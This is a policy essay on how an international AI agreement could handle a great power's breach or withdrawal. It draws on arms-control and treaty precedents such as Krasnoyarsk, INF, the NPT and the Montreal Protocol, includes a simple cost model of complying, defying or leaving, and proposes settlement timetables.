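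By one estimate, about 90% of threats to leave an international organisation were not carried out, because governments mostly use them to bargain. In 2018 Trump announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail. He won lower costs for American mail, particularly relative to China's, and cancelled the withdrawal before the waiting period ended. About half of the states that do leave an organisation later return.

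A board still shouldn't assume that a great power is bluffing. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi counted more than 120 threats to leave regional organisations since 1945 and more than 50 actual exits, so the ratio of exits to threats is much higher than one in ten. But some governments may have left without threatening first, and the two teams may define a threat differently.

States are more likely to leave when their preferences have diverged from other members' and when their power is declining relative to others'. A declining state expects its bargaining position to get worse, while a rising one can wait. The United States looks more likely to leave than China on both counts.

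Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also found that states are no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement than other organisations. This is mildly encouraging, but it compares types of organisation, so it is weak evidence of how a member would react to having just lost a vote. Governments that join strict bodies may also be the ones that expect to comply. The question isn't settled, and other political scientists argue that an organisation's growing authority does provoke exits.

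Most organisations survive a departure. In an earlier article, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), the same two researchers doubted any general link between withdrawals and an organisation's collapse. But collapse is more likely when a founding member leaves, and other states are more likely to follow a powerful state out. After Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, eight more countries left within five years. The United States and China would both be founders of an AI agreement, and together would account for most of what it limited.

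The dataset also leaves out the closest parallels to an AI agreement, because the NPT has no secretariat of its own and many arms control treaties have had only two parties. Individual cases are more informative about these agreements.

### North Korea

On February 25, 1993, the IAEA Board asked North Korea to accept a special inspection of two undeclared sites. On March 12, North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. The treaty allows this on three months' notice if a state decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Board didn't find North Korea in noncompliance until April 1, so the finding can't have caused the notice. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on June 11, a day before it would have taken effect, after talks with the United States.

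North Korea left the NPT for good when the deal that grew out of those talks collapsed. In October 2002, American officials accused it of secretly enriching uranium, and in November the United States and its partners stopped the fuel oil they had been supplying. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On January 10, 2003, it announced that it would be out of the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier. The NPT's members have never formally decided whether the withdrawal was valid. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council again that February, but the Council imposed no penalties.

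### Canada and the Kyoto Protocol

Canada left the Kyoto Protocol before anyone could find that it had missed its target. It had promised that its emissions from 2008 to 2012 would average 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2009 they were about 17% above it. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw. He said staying in would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars, largely for emissions credits from other countries.

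Withdrawal took a year, so Canada left the protocol on December 15, 2012, about two weeks before the target period ended and long before anyone could check the final figures. It faced no penalty. Kent also complained that the protocol did not cover the two largest emitters, the United States and China. The United States had never ratified it, and it set no limit for China. Canada therefore lost very little restraint from other countries by leaving.

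### Iran

Iran is still in the NPT, 21 years after the Board first found it in noncompliance. Iranian lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill within two weeks of the Board's September 2026 vote to report Iran to the Security Council, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that they were still discussing withdrawal in November. On November 23, foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei said that Iran had not decided to leave, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

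The Board's vote is only one possible reason for the bill. In the same week, the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Iran's top security official, Mohsen Rezaei, said the decision on leaving the NPT would depend on how the United States behaved, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). He has also said Iran might leave if the attacks resumed.

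Iran's cooperation with inspectors has nearly collapsed, however. It is hard to tell how much of this the June 2025 finding caused, because Israel attacked the next day. Iranian officials blame the bombing, an explanation that suits Iran because it makes someone else responsible for the breach. Iran suspended cooperation under a law passed that month, citing the IAEA's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Israel and the United States attacked again in February 2026. This November Iran told the agency that it could not discuss inspections while Trump was threatening more strikes, though it promised to resume them when conditions allowed, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

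Earlier decisions by the Board are better evidence, because no air strikes followed them. When the Board criticised Iran in June 2022, Iran began removing 27 of the agency's surveillance cameras. After another critical resolution that November, Iran started enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade, at its underground plant at Fordow. On June 12, 2025, in the hours between the finding and the first Israeli strikes, Iran announced a new enrichment site. Each time, Iran cut access or expanded its programme but stayed in the treaty.

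An IAEA Board resolution in November 2025 probably did less damage to Iran's cooperation with the agency than Iran had suggested it would. Iran warned beforehand that the resolution would "adversely affect" its cooperation, according to L'Orient Today. It then ended its two-month-old inspection agreement with the agency, but it had already called that agreement void and had done nothing to carry it out, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

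The September 2026 report to the Council didn't end inspectors' access either. Iran hadn't let inspectors into any nuclear facility in the months before the report, according to the UK government. Three days after the vote, inspectors began a visit to the Bushehr power plant, the Associated Press reported.

The IAEA seems to have lost most of its access because of the bombing and only some because of the finding. The two are partly linked, since Israel reportedly timed its first attack to follow the vote. But other countries are very unlikely to bomb the United States or China over a finding, so Iran's reactions in 2022 are a better guide to what either country might do than Iran's reaction to the war.

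### The danger before the vote

No exit closely followed a finding in these cases. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal when inspectors asked to see two sites, and Canada left when it expected a bill. Eight months before the ICJ ruled for Nicaragua, the United States gave notice that it would no longer accept the court's compulsory jurisdiction. A country might therefore be most likely to leave an AI agreement when the board orders a challenge inspection, before it has found anything.

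Great powers that lost a ruling have often stayed in the agreement and ignored the ruling. China could have left the law of the sea convention on a year's notice after the 2016 award against it, but it stayed and kept the convention's benefits. Whether the United States or China could do the same under an AI agreement would depend on how the other responded.

### A model of the choice

A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate when a finding would bring a state back into compliance and when it would push the state out of the agreement. Suppose a board has found the United States or China in breach. That state has three options.

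- It can comply, at a cost of C. It might have to stop a training run, for example, and delete the model.
- It can stay in the agreement and defy the board. This saves C, but the rival may then abandon its own limits. If the rival's continued restraint is worth R to the accused, and q is the chance that defiance ends it, defiance costs qR on average.
- It can leave. It then loses the rival's restraint for certain and pays a penalty, S, such as lost trade. But it also escapes the burden of membership, M, which includes inspections and limits on its companies. Leaving costs R + S − M.

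The state chooses whichever costs least. In the table, C is 30, S is 5 and M is 20.

| R (worth of the rival's restraint) | q (chance that defiance ends it) | Comply | Defy | Leave | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 30 | 20 | 85 | Defy |
| 100 | 0.5 | 30 | 50 | 85 | Comply |
| 40 | 0.2 | 30 | 8 | 25 | Defy |
| 40 | 0.8 | 30 | 32 | 25 | Leave |
| 20 | 0.5 | 30 | 10 | 5 | Leave |

A finding matters in this model if it raises q, which can lead a defiant state to comply or to leave the agreement, depending on R. When R is 100, raising q from 0.2 to 0.5 makes the state comply. When R is 40, raising q from 0.2 to 0.8 makes it leave.

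With these numbers, a finding can drive a state out only if R, the value it places on its rival's restraint, is between 15 and 45. The upper limit is C + M − S, the point where leaving and complying are equally bad for the state. Above that, the state will never leave, however high q goes, because it is better off complying. A state with R below 15 gains by leaving and would go without any finding.

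Drafters can narrow that range by reducing the burden of complying or increasing the penalty for leaving. Cutting C from 30 to 20 moves the line from 45 to 35, and so does raising S from 5 to 15. Either change would keep the state with R = 40 and q = 0.8 in the agreement. Cutting C is more practical, since hardly anyone can penalise the United States or China. For instance, the board could let the state keep the forbidden model sealed under joint supervision instead of requiring its deletion.

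### Would a finding change what the rival does?

A finding might not raise q much if the rival's spies had already confirmed the breach, because the rival would have decided how to respond before the board met.

The effect would be larger if the rival were unsure about the violation or preferred to ignore it. A government that wanted to protect a trade deal could ignore a secret report from its own spies, but a published finding would be harder to ignore. Its generals and AI companies would cite the finding as a reason to drop the limits. But a finding that came with a timetable for correction could lower q for a while by giving the rival a reason to wait.

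The value of the rival's restraint depends first on how dangerous each government thinks the other's AI is. It also depends on developers in other countries, because the rival's restraint is worth much less if a company in a third country is about to build the same system. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

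R would probably fall as the agreement aged. A limit on computing power restrains AI development less each year as algorithms improve, while inspections stay just as burdensome. A finding that would bring a state back into compliance in the agreement's first year could drive it out in the fifth. Regularly updating the limit would do more to keep the two powers in than a harsher penalty for leaving.

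### What the model leaves out

Domestic politics could lead the United States to leave even if it benefited from China's restraint. American presidents have long ended treaties without asking the Senate, so a president who had campaigned against the agreement could withdraw by sending a letter. Rejoining might again require a two-thirds vote of the Senate. A 2023 law forbids a president to leave NATO without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress. Congress could pass a similar law for an AI agreement, though no court has ruled on whether such a law is constitutional. China's leaders face no comparable obstacle to leaving, but they also don't face an election that could bring an opponent of the agreement to power.

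A finding could also make compliance harder. A leader who would have stopped a run quietly may refuse after a public condemnation, because stopping would look like submission. Suppose that R is 100 and a finding raises q to 0.5, but also doubles C to 60. The state then expects to lose 50 by defying the board and 60 by complying, so it defies the board despite the finding.

Another assumption in the model is that each government sees some value in mutual restraint. Some officials in both countries may believe that whoever builds the most advanced AI first will dominate the other permanently. For them, complying means giving up the chance to dominate, so C might be 1,000. If R is still 100 and q is 0.5, the expected loss is 50 from defiance and 85 from leaving, so the state stays in the agreement and cheats. It leaves only when q rises above 0.85. Such a government would have good reason to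 stay as long as it could, since leaving would free its rival to race openly.

This suggests that an exit is not always the worst result. A member that stays and cheats gets ahead while keeping the other side restrained, but one that leaves at least warns everyone. The board can't tell from membership alone whether a limit is working.

### The draft agreement's price for leaving

The superintelligence agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted tries to strongly discourage withdrawal. Under Article XV, a state may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, which is almost the NPT's wording. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, help the other members ensure that it cannot build dangerous AI after it leaves.

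In particular, it must hand over its "covered chip clusters" and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. The draft defines a covered chip cluster as any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The United States would have to give up or destroy almost all its AI data centres.

Members could also use force against a state that has left the agreement. Article XII lets any member take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that a government, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence. These include hacking, seizing chips and military strikes. They should be a last resort, must be necessary and proportionate, and must stop once the threat is gone. A member that acts must publish its reasons, and the Executive Council reviews the action but need not approve it in advance.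 Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions.

The legal basis for this is weak. The draft relies on the right to self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many governments reject a right to strike first against a threat that is not imminent. The Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. In any case, a state that had left would be unlikely to feel bound by its earlier promise not to retaliate.

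Nuclear weapons are the larger obstacle. Scher and colleagues' precedents for force and sabotage are the bombing of Iraq in 1998, a cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010 and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had a nuclear weapon. The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994, but nobody has attacked the country since it got nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing both know that a Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Virginia, or an American one on a data centre in Guizhou, could start a nuclear war.

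The draft sets the model's S very high, but a penalty counts only to the extent that the departing state expects to suffer it. A penalty of 1,000 that the state thinks has a 1% chance of happening adds only 10 to S. That could still tip a close decision, and hacking is a more credible threat than bombing. But keeping a reluctant member in is not worth a 1% chance of war between nuclear powers.

Articles XII and XV would bind weaker countries much better than they would bind the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. If a middle-sized country gave notice of withdrawal, those two could cut off its supply of chips without fearing its army. The draft's voting rules are also strict for every country except the same two.

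Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are difficult to build in practice, but they mention other ways to do it. The two powers could install switches in each other's data centres to let either permanently shut down the other's chips. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working, so the others could disable a departing state's chips by withholding approval. Or members could put their most important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them.

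Regular approval is the most promising of these because it requires no attack and works without the departing state's help. But it would let a rival threaten to shut down hospitals and banks that run on the same chips during a crisis unrelated to AI. China makes some of its own chips and could build them without the lock. Both armed forces would surely insist on exempting theirs. The lock might be acceptable if it only stopped chips from working together in the very large groups that training needs.

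### Is a year's notice too long?

The one-year notice period is a long time in AI. The site in the secret-run example could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, and in a year it could complete 12 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Scher and colleagues expect a Chinese company to catch up with a paused United States in six months, half the notice period.

A year-long notice period does no harm if the departing state spends it dismantling its clusters under inspection. It becomes a problem if the state gives notice and then obstructs the inspectors. Its rival could give notice the same day, and both would spend the year preparing to race as soon as it ended.

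But shorter notice would leave less time to change a government's mind. In 1993, North Korea reversed its decision to withdraw one day before its three-month notice period ended, and the United States stayed in the postal union because it had time to negotiate. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say that most organisations have waiting periods of six months to a year, and they advise the remaining members not to treat an announcement as final.

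It would probably be best to keep the one-year notice period for withdrawal but impose new obligations as soon as a state gives notice. The departing state would get no approval for new large training runs and would have to accept more inspectors. If it shut them out for more than a few days, the other members could stop selling it chips without waiting for the year to end. The United States could bear this more easily than most states, but it would still lose something by obstructing inspectors early.

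The agreement should also let the board finish any case about what a state did before it left. In 2009, the Security Council affirmed in Resolution 1887 that a state remains responsible for violations of the NPT it committed before withdrawing. The board could not force a former member to comply, but a government would gain less by doing what Canada did and leaving to avoid a finding.

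## Can a breach be settled without a formal finding?

A board that worries about driving the United States or China out of the agreement could let the accused government correct the breach before voting on it. The United States and the Soviet Union settled many of their nuclear disputes this way in the 1970s, without a judge or a vote. Other treaties provide for helping the offender, publishing facts without a verdict, or blaming a company, though all of these methods involve tradeoffs.

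### The Standing Consultative Commission

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles, and an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers. Later that year they set up a Standing Consultative Commission in Geneva to handle complaints about both. Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers. The two governments' *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Standing Consultative Commission* (1972) required them to meet at least twice a year and allowed either commissioner to call an extra session. The commission could not rule against either side because it could only record what both agreed.

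By 1979 the United States had raised eight questions there and the Soviet Union six, according to a State Department account printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). One of the American questions concerned a Soviet air-defence radar that seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles, possibly a step towards a forbidden missile defence. The Soviet Union denied any violation, but the activity stopped soon after the Americans complained.

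In 1976 the Soviet Union was late in dismantling 41 old launchers. It admitted this before the Americans could raise it, promised to finish by June 1, and agreed that no more submarines with replacement launchers would begin sea trials until then. It kept both promises. The United States also gave way when the Soviet Union complained that large shelters over American missile silos blocked its satellites' view. The United States said the shelters only kept out the weather, but it cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979.

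Neither government had to admit a violation, and secrecy made it easier to avoid doing so. The Standing Consultative Commission's regulations kept its proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner, told the senators that this let the two sides clear up an ambiguity before outsiders declared the agreements were collapsing.

The commission did less well when the rules were unclear. The interim agreement limited "heavy" missiles without defining them, and the Soviet Union then deployed a missile much larger than the Americans had expected. The two sides settled the definition only in their next treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported a broader complaint from Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary under Reagan, that the commission was built to deal with ambiguities, while the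 problem was violations.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 American intelligence detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because one deep inland could help run a national missile defence. This one was more than 450 miles from the nearest border and faced northeast, across Siberia. *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985) reports that the American commissioner asked for construction to stop. His Soviet counterpart called the charge groundless and said the radar would track spacecraft. The American replied that the radar was badly placed to follow Soviet launches or landings.

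The Soviet Union seems to have chosen the Krasnoyarsk site to save money, though many in Washington thought it was preparing a missile defence. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) draws on a book by two former Soviet arms control experts, who wrote that the defence minister and the General Staff chose the site because building at a permitted one in the far north would have been much harder.

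The Soviet Union tried to negotiate an end to the dispute. In July 1988 it offered to dismantle the radar if the United States promised to keep to the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. That September Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze proposed turning the site into an international space centre, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the dispute had become a matter of "face" and that the Americans were determined to extract a confession.

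American officials were also arguing over whether to call the radar a "material breach", a legal term for a violation serious enough to let the other side suspend the treaty. Reagan's national security adviser, Colin Powell, sent him a staff paper on the question, *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*. Opponents of the label warned that using it and then doing nothing would look weak. Under both options in the paper, however, the United States would threaten to sign no new treaty on strategic weapons until the Soviet Union resolved the violation. At the treaty's review in August 1988, the American delegation repeated the threat but said only that the United States would have to consider declaring a material breach, according to the U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988).

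Privately, the Americans tried to make the breach easier to correct. In *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, Nitze and Timbie advised the secretary of state that the Soviet Union had to destroy the two antennas and the buildings that held them but could keep the power supply and support buildings. Their test was whether building a new radar there would take as long as the treaty's negotiators had expected in 1972.

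Mikhail Gorbachev told President George H. W. Bush in September 1989 that he would take the radar down without conditions. On October 23 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station had been "an open violation" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Dismantling had begun by the following May (Los Angeles Times, *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990). Bush and Gorbachev signed the START treaty on strategic weapons in July 1991.

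### The INF Treaty and New START

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, having raised the matter privately the year before. The treaty had a bilateral commission, but the two sides did not convene it until November 2016. *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes* (Reif, 2016) noted that the commission had last met 13 years earlier.

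Russia said the United States had not given it enough information to identify the missile, but the United States denied this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Are We Nearing the End of the INF Treaty?* The United States did not publish the missile's Russian name, 9M729, until late 2017. Russia then said the missile's range was just under 500 kilometres, and complained about American drones and missile defences. A second meeting of the commission did not settle the dispute. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August.

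New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed inspections. Both governments stopped inspections during the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. It then called off a November meeting of the treaty's commission, citing American policy on Ukraine. In January 2023 the State Department concluded that Russia was "not in compliance", as *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) recounts. Weeks later President Putin suspended Russia's participation.

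The State Department condemned Russia for refusing inspections and cancelling a meeting, both of which were easy to prove. The United States still thought Russia had probably kept to the warhead limit through 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. But inspections never resumed, and New START expired on February 5, 2026.

### Why did Krasnoyarsk end differently?

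The commission did little to settle the dispute. The Soviet commissioner rejected the complaint there in 1983, and the two countries' leaders and foreign ministers resolved it six years later. Gorbachev wanted a new arms treaty, and the United States would not sign one while the radar stood. In 2019 and 2023, the United States was not withholding anything that Putin wanted as much.

The evidence also differed. Nobody could hide a radar 30 storeys high, and its location proved the violation. A missile's range is harder to prove in public, because the best evidence comes from secret monitoring of test flights. A finished training run, like a missile's range, is harder to prove in public than the radar was.

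Giving up the radar was also fairly easy. It was unfinished, and Gorbachev could blame his predecessors for it, whereas Putin would have had to scrap a working missile deployed under his own government. The United States had become less attached to the INF Treaty, partly because the treaty did not limit China's missiles. No one can say which difference mattered most, but an AI agreement could reproduce some of the leverage the United States had in the radar case by making something both powers want, such as access to new chips, depend on settling old disputes.

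### How the ozone treaty handled Russia

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. It required industrial countries to stop producing and consuming chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, by the start of 1996. In May 1995 Russia, whose economy had collapsed, told the other members that it would miss the deadline and asked for more time.

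The protocol has an Implementation Committee of ten governments, which looks for an amicable solution and makes recommendations to the full membership. A state can report its own difficulties to the committee, which treated Russia's statement as such a report and asked for data and a plan. In December 1995 the members noted that Russia was still in compliance but expected it to fall out of compliance in 1996. They supported international funding for the phase-out if Russia reported on its progress, and restricted its exports of the chemicals, allowing them mainly to other former Soviet republics. Russia objected to the trade limits, but the members adopted the decision anyway.

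The parties to the Montreal Protocol later recorded that Russia had broken the rules. The finding was one step in a plan that Russia was already carrying out. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, gave about $60 million, and a group of governments that included the United States helped pay to close the factories. Russia stopped making CFCs in December 2000, almost five years late.

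This is the most encouraging case of a great power correcting a breach with an international body's help, but Russia was poor and had reported itself. The United States and China don't need money to stop a training run. An AI committee could instead offer them, for example, supervised computing time for medical research or permission to keep serving existing models at the site. The 2024 study *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests sharing safe AI applications to attract members, though this would appeal more to countries that lack them. The procedure also depends on a confession, so it suits a government that discovers a company's breach far better than one that is hiding its own.

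### Reports without a verdict

A body can also publish the facts and let each government judge them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the treaty banning all nuclear tests, signed in 1996, relies on a network of about 300 sensor stations. The treaty is not yet in force, but its organisation in Vienna already sends the data and its analysis to signatory states, including the United States and China. The organisation reports whether and where the ground shook, and governments decide whether a nuclear test caused it.

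In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret test in June 2020. The organisation replied that its stations had recorded two very small seismic events that day, too small for it to identify the cause. This did not resolve the accusation, but it let other governments see how much the public evidence could establish.

In the case of the secret training run, the secretariat would report only facts, as the IAEA's staff do, but no board would vote afterwards. The secretariat might give the chip count and the power readings and note that the government withheld the logs. With no vote, the accused could not win by persuading a dozen governments to abstain. But no penalty could follow automatically, and a government that wanted to stay friendly with the accused could call the report inconclusive and do nothing.

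### Blaming the company

Governments already use this method in shipping. Under regional agreements, port inspectors check foreign ships against international safety rules and detain those that fail. The owner has to make repairs. Nobody formally condemns the country where the ship is registered, though a country with many detained ships appears on a published list of poor performers.

An AI body could similarly find that the operator of a data centre had exceeded the limit. The government would then be responsible for enforcement instead of being accused of a breach itself. It could fine the company, seal the model and report that it had done its duty. International law partly supports this approach. A private company's acts are not normally attributed to the state unless the state directed them, though the state may still be at fault for failing to supervise the company.

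Inspectors would need the backing of national laws. Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* points out that the OPCW, for example, cannot make a private company in San Francisco submit its model evaluations for outside review. An agreement should therefore require each member to make the limit binding on its own companies before it takes effect.

The method fails if the government ordered the run. The company takes the blame, the fine goes back to the government, and the army keeps the model. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the government gave the order, since leading AI companies in both countries work with their governments. The best test is whether the government hands over the logs and lets inspectors watch the model being sealed. If it does, it may not matter much who gave the order. If it refuses, the board should treat the breach as the state's own.

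### A timetable for the secret training run

The Krasnoyarsk dispute lasted more than six years, long enough for more than 60 consecutive five-week training runs. A procedure for AI breaches would have to work in days. The schedule below is invented, but some of its deadlines resemble existing or proposed ones. New York's AI law gives developers about 72 hours to report serious incidents, and GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) proposes a similar international deadline.

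| Day | Bilateral commission | Compliance committee | Report without a verdict | Finding against the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The rival complains in private | The government admits the run | A member complains to the secretariat | A member names the site's operator |
| 3 | A special session opens and the site pauses large runs | The site pauses large runs | Inspectors request the logs | The government orders a pause and preserves the logs |
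| 14 | A joint team visits | The government submits a plan | Inspectors visit or record a refusal | Inspectors audit the site |
| 30 | Both sides sign a record of the remedy | Members approve the plan | Every member gets the report | The secretariat publishes its finding and the government seals the model |
| 60 | An unsettled case goes to the board | Missed steps cut chip deliveries | Members respond as they choose | Inaction makes it a case against the state |

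The pause on day 3 matters most, because a second run that began on day 0 would finish on day 35. Reporting without a verdict includes no pause, so it protects the other members least while the facts are in doubt. The other three procedures need the accused government to cooperate within three days. If it refuses, the board at least learns early that a quiet settlement is unlikely.

The remedy could follow Nitze and Timbie's test by returning the offender to its position before the breach. Sealing the forbidden model would mostly achieve this, and the data centre could keep serving customers, much as the power supply at Krasnoyarsk could stay. But inspectors could not erase what researchers had learned from the training run.

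### Should the two powers settle it between themselves?

Supporters of bilateral checking start from what Washington and Beijing might accept. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably not possible now. He wants each country to make its own AI safer for its own reasons, and to use talks to learn how seriously the other takes the risks. This could build the habits that a commission needs, but it would not settle a breach, since there would be no shared limit to break.

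The bilateral record on detection is good. Baker finds that the strongest American and Russian verification systems, including those for the INF Treaty and New START, had no known major failures. The United States detected the banned missile, but the two governments could not agree on how to respond, and better sensors would not have solved that.

Advocates of a multilateral judge reply that dangerous AI would affect everyone, so two governments should not decide in private how much of it to tolerate. According to Lawfare, supporters of an "IAEA for AI" generally want it to set and monitor global safety standards. SIPRI's *Verification* noted an earlier form of this complaint: many states without spy satellites found it highly unsatisfactory to leave checking to the few that had them.

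Other states would lose access to evidence first. Russia's 9M729 missile threatened Europe far more than the United States, but Western European governments had no seat on the INF commission and depended on what American officials chose to show them. They did not publicly endorse the American accusation as a group until December 2018, two months before the United States gave notice of withdrawal.

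They would also lose their say over the remedy. The United States' 1994 settlement with North Korea let the country put off full compliance with its safeguards agreement until builders had made substantial progress on two new reactors. The IAEA therefore had to wait years for the special inspection it had requested. The delay may have been worth accepting in return for freezing the plutonium programme, but the IAEA's other members did not make that decision.

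Private settlements can change the rules as well. Washington and Moscow resolved several disputes through agreed statements defining terms such as "testing in ABM mode", according to *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000). This was harmless in a treaty with two members, but in a larger AI agreement, the two powers could privately decide that some kind of training didn't count towards the limit while everyone else kept to the stricter reading. A trade deal could also tempt them to overlook each other's breaches, and Sheehan himself warns against using AI safety talks to bargain over American chip controls.

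The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and expects a future AI treaty to need a hybrid of existing compliance models. For disputes between the two powers, a hybrid could give them 30 days to settle in private, then require them to tell all members what happened, how they corrected it and whether they had reinterpreted any rule. They would not have to disclose how they learned of the problem. Any member could then ask the board to reopen a settlement that left the forbidden AI model in use. The two governments would lose some privacy, but even the Standing Consultative Commission was not completely secret, since American officials reported its specific understandings to several committees of Congress.
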